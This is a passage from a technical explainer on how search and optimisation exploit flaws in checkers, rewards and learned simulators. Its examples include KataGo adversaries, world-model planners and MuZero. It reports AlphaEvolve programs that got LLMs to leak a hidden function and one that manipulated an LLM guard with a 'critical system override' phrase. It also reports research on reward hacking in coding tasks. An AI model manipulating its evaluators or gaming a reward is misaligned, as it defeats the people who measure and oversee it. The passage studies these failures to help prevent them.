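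Exact arithmetic is a more thorough fix, but it can exclude real solutions. To count how often points lie on lines, the mathematicians allowed only whole-number coordinates for the points and fractions for the slopes and intercepts of the lines. The checker could then test exactly whether each point lay on a line, but the restriction ruled out some genuine arrangements that don't fit on a whole-number grid. An engineer can still use a faster, approximate checker during the search and then recompute the best results exactly, since a genuine solution will keep its score.

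An exact checker can still test too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematicians told AlphaEvolve to find a method for square grids of any size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve reached the optimum on all of those grids but gave inconsistent results on other sizes.

In one of two experiments that used cheap language models inside the checker, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a model that had been given it. The model was instructed never to reveal the function, but certain phrasings made it do so, and the best programs were soon those that extracted the answer fastest. The mathematicians closed the loophole by restricting the model's replies to yes or no and treating anything else as yes.

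The other experiment was a logic puzzle in which a program questioned guards, some of whom lied, to find a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should always win, but it earned only $83 on average because the models playing the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The program that finally earned the full $110 told the guard that a "critical system override" required it to tell the truth. Because the models playing the guards were unreliable, a correct solution scored lower than a manipulative one, which created the incentive to cheat.

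Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a computer-checkable proof or an expert to certify the result. Georgiev and colleagues used two other AI systems to help obtain a computer-checked proof for one of their constructions. Such a proof rules out rounding errors, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the intended statement.

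Not every agent finds the loopholes in a checker. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. When they instead fine-tuned models on examples of hacking, the GPT-OSS family generalized it much more readily. If one model doesn't hack the tests, that is therefore only weak evidence that the tests have no loopholes.

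### A wrong value function under perfect rules

A Go program has exact rules and a reward that matches the goal of winning. When an unusual opponent beats a strong program, the flaw is therefore probably in the neural network.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with tree search. The researchers trained an opponent, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

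The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, even if human players would normally agree to remove them as dead. So even in Go, the coded rules can differ slightly from the game people have in mind. After the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

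The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The adversary won 97 percent of games against the unrepaired version at 4,096 visits (passes of KataGo's tree search) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary is not a good player in general, and amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

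For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent, and it often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value estimate is about 0.99 too high. More search helped, but the adversary still won 82 percent of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72 percent when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. A search that reaches the capture will find it, but any line that stops earlier relies on the same faulty estimate.

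In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its training games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but further training made it dangerous again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and added two of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use. New ring attacks beat them all:

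| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| The same, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5 |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The adversaries differ in design and training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The defences did make attacks take more computing power, and the nine-round version beat nearly all the earlier attacks it had trained against. But an adversary that took only about a quarter as much computing power to train beat it in 42 percent of games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that learns mainly by playing itself may seldom explore the positions an unusual opponent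 would create, so its value function may learn little about them.

### Reruns and extra search

An exploit of the reward or the rules in an exact simulator also works in the environment where people judge the agent, as the boat's exploit did. It will work again if the starting state and any random events are the same, but a slightly different start can break it, as in Q*bert.

Extra search can help separate a faulty reward or rule from a faulty value function. If the simulator really awards the points, a stronger search will find the same loophole or a better one. If the value function is overestimating, the error may shrink as the search looks further ahead. One adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The original ring attack weakened far more slowly, and still won most of its games against about 2,400 times as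 much search. An estimate that persists under extra search may therefore still be wrong, so the engineer should play the position out to the end and compare the result with the estimate.

In a two-player game, the result of that test depends heavily on the opponent. KataGo predicts the results of games against itself much more accurately than the results of games it loses to the adversary, so testing it in self-play would have made its value function look accurate. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they trained an adversary to look for them.

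## Look for the errors a planner finds in a learned simulator

A learned simulator overrates some plans and underrates others. A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so it is likely to pick an overrated one, even if the simulator's errors average to zero and nobody designed the planner to look for them.

### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose every plan open to a robot is really worth 10, and the simulator's prediction for each plan is off by an independent random amount from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction. On average, the chosen plan looks worth about 11.5 if there are 10 plans, about 13.2 if there are 1,000, and about 14.9 if there are a million. These figures come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard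 deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which puts the average largest of *n* such errors at about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴. This grows very slowly with *n*.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint. The effect can occur even when the errors aren't normally distributed or independent. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, explains that the average of the highest estimate is never lower than the highest average estimate. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function.

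An overrated plan may still be the best one available. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then has an average prediction of 17.2 and an average true value of 15.8. The overestimate is about 1.4, less than half of what it was when all the plans were equally good. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their earlier figures also shows the overestimate shrinking as the true values move further apart. More search still helps the robot here, since the best-looking of 10 plans has an average true value of only 12.8. Ordinary errors like these make the predicted score too high, but they don't make a stronger planner worse than a weaker one.

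### How rare, large errors do more damage

Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 is worthless but has a prediction of 30, perhaps because the simulator lets the robot drive through a rack. A search that draws *n* plans at random includes at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.999^*n*. If it does, it will almost certainly choose it. With the other plans as before, the averages are:

| Plans compared | Chance of including a worthless plan (percent) | Predicted value of the chosen plan | Real value of the chosen plan |
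|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 25.3 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

The predicted value improves with every increase in search, but the real value improves only slightly up to 100 plans and then collapses. Testing the simulator on 100 random plans would probably have missed the problem, because nine in ten such tests would not have included a worthless plan.

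Real planners don't draw plans independently, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. Two similar plans usually share most of their errors, so a thousand slight variations on one route through the aisle count as far fewer than a thousand independent draws, and may never come near the faulty rack. But the cross-entropy method draws each new batch of plans around the best of the last batch. Once an overrated plan is among the best, the next batch contains many plans like it, and the simulator probably overrates those too. A planner that follows gradients can move towards an error without drawing it by chance.

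### Unfamiliar states and long predictions

Large errors are most common in states unlike those in the training data, and a planner searching for a high return can end up there. This is called distribution shift. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues explain one way it happens with simulated robots in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021). The recorded states all obey physical constraints, such as a limb keeping the same length. Over a long rollout, a network's predictions drift away from these constraints, and once they violate them, the network's behaviour is close to random. The planner can then pick whichever random behaviour earns the most reward.

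Errors also compound, because the simulator uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) demonstrates this with a game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets with bullseyes that move from side to side. The model receives only the current image, so it can't determine which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. A model with the lowest possible error for predictions one step ahead misplaced the bullseyes in its first prediction. The resulting image was unlike any in its training data, so the next prediction contained more mistakes, and after a few steps the targets tended to vanish. Another model made the same one-step errors on real images but could recover from an unrealistic one, and its longer predictions stayed usable.

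Compounding error leads to exploitation only when some sequence of actions produces errors that raise the predicted return, and a long plan offers more chances for this to happen. If targets vanished in the simulator, for example, shooting would look pointless, so the planner would have no reason to seek out that error.

Training a simulator to predict further ahead reduces compounding error, but it doesn't always make the simulator better for planning. Lutter and colleagues got the best results on their tasks when they trained networks on predictions of three to five steps. Training on longer predictions reduced the average error further but lowered the planner's reward on two of the tasks.

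### Plans that resemble adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has adjusted until a neural network gives the wrong answer. To make one from a photograph, an attacker can compute how the network's output changes with each pixel and then alter the pixels accordingly, often too slightly for a person to notice. A gradient-based planner does much the same with its simulator, but alters actions instead of pixels.

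Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, describe planning as an attack by the agent on its own model, and argue that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model's errors. In one example, they trained a neural network on about half a million steps of a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, running under ordinary automatic control. They then used Adam, a standard gradient method, to plan 30 hours of valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. The plan set each valve 300 times, which gave Adam 900 numbers to adjust, and Adam ran for 10,000 iterations.

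The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly. When the researchers ran it in the reactor simulation, the outcome was far from the network's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its safety limit. The network had plenty of data, but all of it came from controllers that didn't operate the valves this abruptly.

To keep the planner near familiar behaviour, Boney and colleagues trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove noise from recorded stretches of operation. It tends to make large corrections to anything unfamiliar, so they lowered each plan's score by a penalty based on the size of the correction. The Adam optimiser then found a plan that reached the targets in about ten hours, much faster than the original controllers, and the learned simulator predicted the plan's outcome well.

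A similar contrast appeared in Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. Without the penalty, Adam failed completely because its actions drove the physics engine into unstable states. With the penalty, it reached an average return of 12,796. The cross-entropy method averaged 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it. Returns varied by roughly 3,000 between runs, so the penalty's benefit is less certain for the cross-entropy method than for Adam. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with one control, neither optimizer noticeably exploited the model. The model was already accurate after a few episodes, and the plans stayed close to its training data.

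### Searching for plans in latent world models

Many recent planners work from camera images. A latent world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how actions will change it. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the latent state of that picture. This distance is called the cost.

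*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners on 50 maze problems using DINO-WM, a latent world model. With gradient descent, the predicted distance to the goal fell as planning continued, but the real distance did not. With the cross-entropy method, the predicted and real distances were almost equal.

A natural explanation is that the model had too little data about the states that gradient descent visited. To test this, the researchers ran the gradient planner's actions in the exact simulator and trained the model further on the results. Success in the maze rose from 68 to 88 percent, but the gap did not shrink. Success stayed at 76 percent on pushing a T-shaped block and at 80 percent on getting through a door in a wall.

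The researchers got better results by making small changes to the recorded states and actions, choosing those that most increased the model's error, and training the model to predict correctly despite them. This reduced the gap and raised success to 98 percent in the maze, 92 percent on the block and 96 percent on the wall. They attribute the improvement to a smoother relationship between actions and predicted cost, which leaves fewer false low points where gradient descent can get stuck. Collecting more data from the planner's mistakes may therefore not be enough if small changes to the model's inputs still make its predictions erratic.

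Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, show how erratic these reactions can be. They took states far from the goal and changed their numbers very slightly in the direction given by the gradient. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in one step with an action of zero. Their planner, GRASP, adjusts the states along the route as well as the actions, with a penalty if one state doesn't follow from the last. To avoid exploiting such errors, it leaves out the gradients of the model's predictions with respect to the states they start from. It still uses the gradients for actions, and adds random noise to the states so that it doesn't settle on a route through a wall.

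Planners that use no gradients can also exploit a latent model. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the cross-entropy method with DINO-WM on 148 problems in which an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. Each round of the search compared 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the exact simulator. The plans solved 56 percent of the problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

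They also compared the predicted and real costs of 50 candidate plans to measure how selection changed during the search. After 10 rounds, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their real costs. After 20 rounds, only 44 percent did, so by then the planner was choosing between plans mostly based on the model's errors.

Agrawal and colleagues' result for the cross-entropy method is compatible with this. They measured the gap in a maze called PointMaze, and when Tian and colleagues tested the same method with DINO-WM on PointMaze, the final plans still solved every problem that an earlier round had solved. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8 percent. So whether a planner is safe depends on the model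 and the task as well as the search method.

Tian and colleagues traced the problem with the door task to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers trained the model further on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent. The model's ordinary validation error had looked normal throughout.

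Limiting each action to the range in the training data helped less, raising success on the door task to 52 percent. On a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, only 3 percent of the planned actions were outside the range without the limit, and adding it didn't reduce the share of solved problems that the planner then lost. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

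### The agent that stopped the fireballs

The Doom agent in *World Models* exploited its simulator even though it was a small network trained without gradients. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next frame's numbers from the current ones, the action and its own memory of the game so far. It also predicted whether the agent would die. The researchers could then train an agent without running the game, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived.

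The controller, which chose the actions, was a single linear formula with 1,088 weights. An evolution strategy tuned the weights to make the agent survive longer in the simulator. Through this tuning, the agent learned to extinguish fireballs, and in some rollouts the monsters never fired at all.

A human player sees only the screen, but the controller's inputs also included the second network's *hidden state*, the memory from which that network generates the next frame. The evolution strategy could therefore find movements that pushed the memory towards states without fireballs. The training data may also have made exploits easier to find, since games played at random probably contained few examples of long, skilful play.

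The second network gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how freely the simulator draws from them. A low temperature makes it almost deterministic, while a high one makes unlikely events more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 games of real Doom:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game | Model gap |
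|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 | – |

Noise helped in at least two ways. It brought back the fireballs, which were missing at 0.10 because the simulator never switched to the possibility in which a monster fires. It also made exploits less reliable, since a trick that requires precise control of the hidden state can fail when the next state is partly random. We can't tell from the table how much each effect contributed.

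Too much noise made it hard for the agent to learn in the simulator. Fireballs moved unpredictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the average real score dropped to 753, although scores varied much less from game to game than at 1.15. The model gap was closest to zero at 1.30, yet the agent trained at 1.15 did better in the real game. An engineer should therefore tune the temperature using the real score, even though this requires some trials outside the simulator.

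### False predictions caused by an attacker

An outsider can also cause a simulator's errors on purpose. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who slightly alter the camera images a latent world model receives. One kind of attack makes the model misidentify the current state, so the agent plans from the wrong one. Another leaves the current state recognizable but makes the model mispredict the effects of actions. In tests on several current models, the false predictions led to failed plans and wrong rankings of behaviour. Attempts to corrupt the training of a new policy were inconclusive. The researchers assumed the attacker knew everything about the model, which is the worst case for a defender. *When the World Lies* (2026) covers a different threat, in which an attacker plants a hidden fault in a world model during training.

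A planner can exploit errors in its own simulator without an attacker. The images it receives are unaltered, and its search changes only the plan. The search favours errors that make a plan look better, whereas an attacker can choose errors that make a good plan look bad. Searching less would reduce the planner's exploitation of the simulator, but would not correct a misread image.

The defences differ as well. Rathbun and colleagues attacked a version of DINO-WM whose predictor, which forecasts the next latent state, had already been adversarially trained, and the model was still vulnerable. The more effective defence was to retrain the encoder, which compresses the images, to give nearly the same latent state for an altered image as for the original. This restored most of the lost planning success.

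### Signs of exploitation

Impossible events in the simulated rollout are the easiest sign to spot. When Lutter and colleagues planned with a learned model of a humanoid, the planner found actions that made it float in mid-air. In a task where a robot had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, the planner planned to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model had correctly predicted collisions between the ball and the cup in ordinary rollouts. Only planning found a sequence of actions that avoided them, so replaying recorded behaviour would not have revealed the fault.

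A plausible rollout is weak evidence that a plan is sound. In Tian and colleagues' door task, the predicted final state of nearly every failed plan was as close to the training data as a real image would be, because the planner had searched for actions that led to a convincing picture of the goal. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar predictions barely separated the failed plans from the successful ones.

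Checking whether the predicted movements matched the planned actions was more useful. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the total action needed to move the agent between two successive predicted states. If the plan called for a much larger action than the predicted movement needed, the planner added a penalty. This raised success on the door task from 39 to 76 percent without correcting the faulty data. The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost solved problems, and it made some of them slightly worse.

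Disagreement between models is another warning sign. An engineer can train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions for the chosen plan. Lutter and colleagues found that disagreement rose where prediction is hard, such as when a walking robot's foot touched the floor. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. On the door task, penalizing disagreement among five networks raised success to only 61 percent, perhaps because they had all learned from the same wrong positions.

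The clearest sign is a simulated score that keeps rising while the real score falls. To check for this, an engineer can save the plan after each round of the search and run every saved plan in the real environment. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first test. Each plan should run to the end without replanning, which can hide the fault. With replanning and a limit of ten rounds per search, the cross-entropy method solved 88 percent of the door problems by its second plan. A single 30-round search using the same faulty model had failed on most of them.

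## Run the same agent with a learned and an exact simulator

The model gap measures how far a learned simulator overrated the plan an agent chose, but not how well the agent would have done with correct predictions, which might have led it to choose a different plan. An engineer can find that out with a *swap test*, which replaces the learned simulator with an exact one, keeps the planner, reward, value function, amount of search and starting states the same, and compares the two versions' scores in the real environment. Researchers have mostly run swap tests in games and physics engines, where an exact simulator is available.

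*Modeling What Changes* (2026) compares exact and learned simulators on a task in which a planner using the cross-entropy method must push an object to within 5 cm of a goal. The planner solved every episode with the exact simulator and none with either of two learned simulators. Random actions solved 15 percent. Only the simulator changed, so the learned simulators' errors caused the failures.

The two simulators failed in different ways, however. One predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 cm without anything touching them, which a planner can exploit. The other failed to predict movement when objects were almost at rest, so the planner had little basis for choosing between plans. A swap test can therefore show that a simulator's errors ruined the plans, but not that the planner exploited them. Retraining the second simulator on more varied data, with different inputs, raised its success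 rate to 23 percent, not significantly better than random.

### How MuZero plans without the rules

The best-known comparison is between AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognize the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a neural network that has three parts:

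- The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as the last few board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and estimates its value and the probability that each action is the one to play.

MuZero applies the representation function once, to the real position, and then looks ahead by applying the dynamics function repeatedly. It gets a list of legal moves only for the real position. Deeper in the tree, the search can try illegal moves or continue after the game has ended, but the network soon learns to give very low probabilities to moves that never occur in its training games.

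To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, runs the model five steps ahead along the actions that the agent actually took, and adds up the errors:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + ℓᵛ(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + ℓᵖ(π*ₖ*, *p*ₖ)] + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted reward *r*ₖ with the observed reward *u*ₖ. The second compares the predicted value *v*ₖ with a target *z*ₖ. This target is the final result in board games, and the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows in Atari games. The third compares the predicted action probabilities *p*ₖ with π*ₖ*, the share of search visits each action received. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

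The predicted probabilities also steer the search, which is why they are called the *policy prior*. At each state in the tree, MuZero picks the action with the highest

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *P*(*s*,*a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)) × *C*.

Here *Q* is the action's average return so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, *P* is its policy prior, and the *N* terms are the same visit counts as in ordinary tree search. *C* starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with *N*(*s*).

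The prior can greatly delay when the search first tries an action. Suppose a state has two actions, the first with a *Q* of 0.8 and the second untried, with a *Q* of 0. If the prior gives each a probability of 0.5, the search tries the first action three times before it tries the second. If the prior gives the second action only 0.01, that number rises to about 3,400. AlphaZero uses the same kind of selection rule. With an exact simulator, the prior mainly saves time, but with a learned model it also limits which of the model's errors the search can reach.

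### Right values from wrong transitions

Nothing in MuZero's loss compares the predicted hidden state with the real next state. The model can be wrong about the board or the screen as long as it gets the rewards, values and action probabilities right. The theory behind this is called *value equivalence*. For a policy π and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, consider the update

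*T*_π *v*(*s*) = expected value of [*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)],

where π chooses the action, *r* is the reward and *s*′ is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if the update gives the same result in both for every policy and function in the sets.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study the weaker condition that each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. They prove that if this holds for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state), then any policy optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Such a model can still have false transitions. In a maze of four rooms, one of their models predicted diagonal moves that the real maze does not allow, but these errors balanced out and left the values of all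 policies unchanged, so a planner can't gain from them.

MuZero's training falls far short of that condition. Grimm and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that its loss limits the error in value only for the policy that generated the data. Suppose the warehouse robot always took the outside route during training. A model that correctly predicts a return of 8 for that route can have no error on the training data but still predict a return of 16 for driving through a rack. The best policy in the model then drives into the rack. Grimm and colleagues added a loss term that trains the model on the values of stored past policies, and the median score over 57 Atari games rose.

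Value equivalence also makes such a model harder to inspect. An engineer can see the error when a simulated robot passes through a wall, but MuZero's rollouts are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any picture. Comparing the agent's scores when it plans with the learned model and with an exact simulator is one of the few ways to find out whether the model's errors matter.

### More search in Go and Atari

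Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with 800 passes of the search per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds. They then compared it with AlphaZero at equal search times of up to 10 seconds per move. MuZero gained as much strength from longer searches as AlphaZero did, so searching up to a hundred times longer than in training did not cause damaging errors.

This comparison only approximates a swap test, because each program had its own network, trained with its own simulator. Playing strength against ordinary opponents is also a limited measure, since KataGo was superhuman by that measure before a specially trained adversary exposed the errors in its value function.

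In Atari games, MuZero trained with 50 passes per move. Its scores rose slightly up to about 100 passes, then levelled off and fell a little in much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this happened because the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. But MuZero played well even with a single pass, which just follows the policy prior, so perhaps the policy had already learned most of what a longer search could find. They did not test an exact simulator in Atari, so either explanation could be right.

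Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues made that comparison in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained MuZero on tasks that included two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three tasks controlling simulated jointed bodies, and Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman. The agents normally used 10 to 50 passes per move on these tasks. After training, the researchers let them use up to 625, with either the learned model or the exact simulator.

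If each agent's normal score counts as 100, the median score with the learned model at 625 passes was 4.7 points lower. With the exact simulator, extra search raised the median by only about 2 points. The model's errors therefore did some harm under heavy search, but perfect predictions would not have improved these agents much. One reason is that the trained agents hardly depended on search, scoring only 7.4 points less than normal without it. Most of the benefit of planning had come during training, which the swap did not affect.

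Ms. Pacman was an exception, since its score more than doubled with the exact simulator at 625 passes. But the simulator gave the agent information it would not normally have. The player can eat the ghosts for a limited time, and the agent sees only the four most recent frames, which don't show when that time will run out. The simulator tracks this, so a search could find out by looking ahead. Hamrick and colleagues warn that the gain may therefore be more than any realistic model could achieve. A fair swap test would limit the exact simulator to what the agent can observe, for example by starting each rollout from a random state that fits the recent frames.

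The model mattered more in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, the reward rose very slightly up to 125 passes and then fell sharply. With the exact simulator, it did not start to fall until 3,125 passes. Transition errors can't explain the decline with the exact simulator, so the value function or the policy prior must have caused it. They probably contributed to the decline with the learned model too, alongside the model's errors.

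The researchers found an even clearer case when they replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Scores fell sharply with both the learned model and the exact simulator. A Sokoban player has five actions, so five passes are enough to try each one and pick the action with the highest estimated value. Choosing actions this way did much worse than following the policy prior without any search. The value function seems to have been least accurate for states reached by actions that the policy rarely takes, and breadth-first search tries those actions as often as any others.

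### Searching without the policy prior

Breadth-first search could not show how much harm the model's own errors do without a policy prior, because the value function failed first. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) therefore removed the value function from the search and estimated the return from each new state by continuing with random actions in the simulator. They trained MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They then tested the learned and exact simulators, each with either MuZero's own prior or one that gave every action the same probability.

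With a prior that gave every action equal probability, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the exact simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With MuZero's own prior, search in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but search in the exact simulator improved on it much more. In Breakout, search in the learned model never beat the prior.

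To find out why the prior helped, He and colleagues listed every sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) from a sample of states and compared the total reward the model predicted for each sequence with the true total. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole, they also confirmed that search visited sequences with larger errors when it used equal probabilities instead of the policy prior. The prior thus keeps the search close to the behaviour that produced the training data, where the model is most accurate.

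A search that stays near the current policy may miss a better one that the agent has not yet tried. It does, however, avoid the prediction errors found in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where models saved early in training were poor at predicting the returns of policies that the same agent adopted later.

He et al. measured the size of each error but not its direction. The search without a prior may have failed because it favoured plans whose returns were overestimated, or because the errors scrambled the ranking of plans. Comparing the predicted and real returns of the plans it chose would help to separate these explanations.

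### When an exact simulator makes training fail

All of these tests changed the simulator after training, whereas *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) changed it before training. The paper studies offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without new trials. The usual method trains a simulator on the recordings, starts many rollouts from recorded states, and trains a policy and a value function on the results. The rollouts often last only one to five steps, so that errors don't have time to compound. Most methods also subtract a penalty wherever the simulator is uncertain.

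When an exact simulator replaced the learned one, the score of MOBILE, the best of the earlier methods, dropped from 112.6 to 6.1 on data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An expert policy scores roughly 100. If simulator errors were the main difficulty, the exact simulator should have improved the score.

The cause lies in how the value function learns. After each simulated step from state *s* to state *s*′, the algorithm updates the value of the action *a* that it took:

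*Q*(*s*,*a*) ← *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)).

The update corrects the value at *s* using the value at *s*′. Some states are so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. They appear in the updates as *s*′ but never as *s*, so the algorithm uses their values without correcting them.

Suppose the warehouse robot trains with rollouts of five moves, and one square is five moves from the nearest recorded state. The value function happens to start that square at 50, although no delivery can return more than 20. No rollout ever continues from the square, so nothing lowers the estimate. With a reward of −1 per move and no discounting, the square before it gets a value of 49, and the recorded state gets 45. The robot learns to head for a worthless square, even though every transition in its simulator is correct.

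With a neural network, the estimates can keep growing, probably because raising the values of nearby states also raises the value that nothing corrects. In one of Sims and colleagues' experiments, which used a learned simulator but no penalty, the value estimates passed 10 billion. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless stream of equal rewards adds up to only 100 times the reward for one step, so the simulator would have had to predict rewards of about 100 million per step to justify such values. The predicted rewards actually averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards, so the enormous value gap arose despite a negligible model gap.

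Sims and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a small environment where an agent moves around a plane. The transitions were exact, but rollouts lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The agent ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the researchers corrected the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of sampled states, the agent learned the task.

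Correct values are not available in practice, so Sims and colleagues developed Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL). It trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates for *s*′ in each update. The networks tend to give similar estimates for states they have trained on and different estimates for the rest. If four of them value the unreachable square at 50, 14, 12 and 9, the update uses 9, and the robot has much less reason to go there. The table gives average scores for some of the nine datasets in the comparison. The labels after the robots' names describe the skill of the policies that produced the data.

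| Data | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

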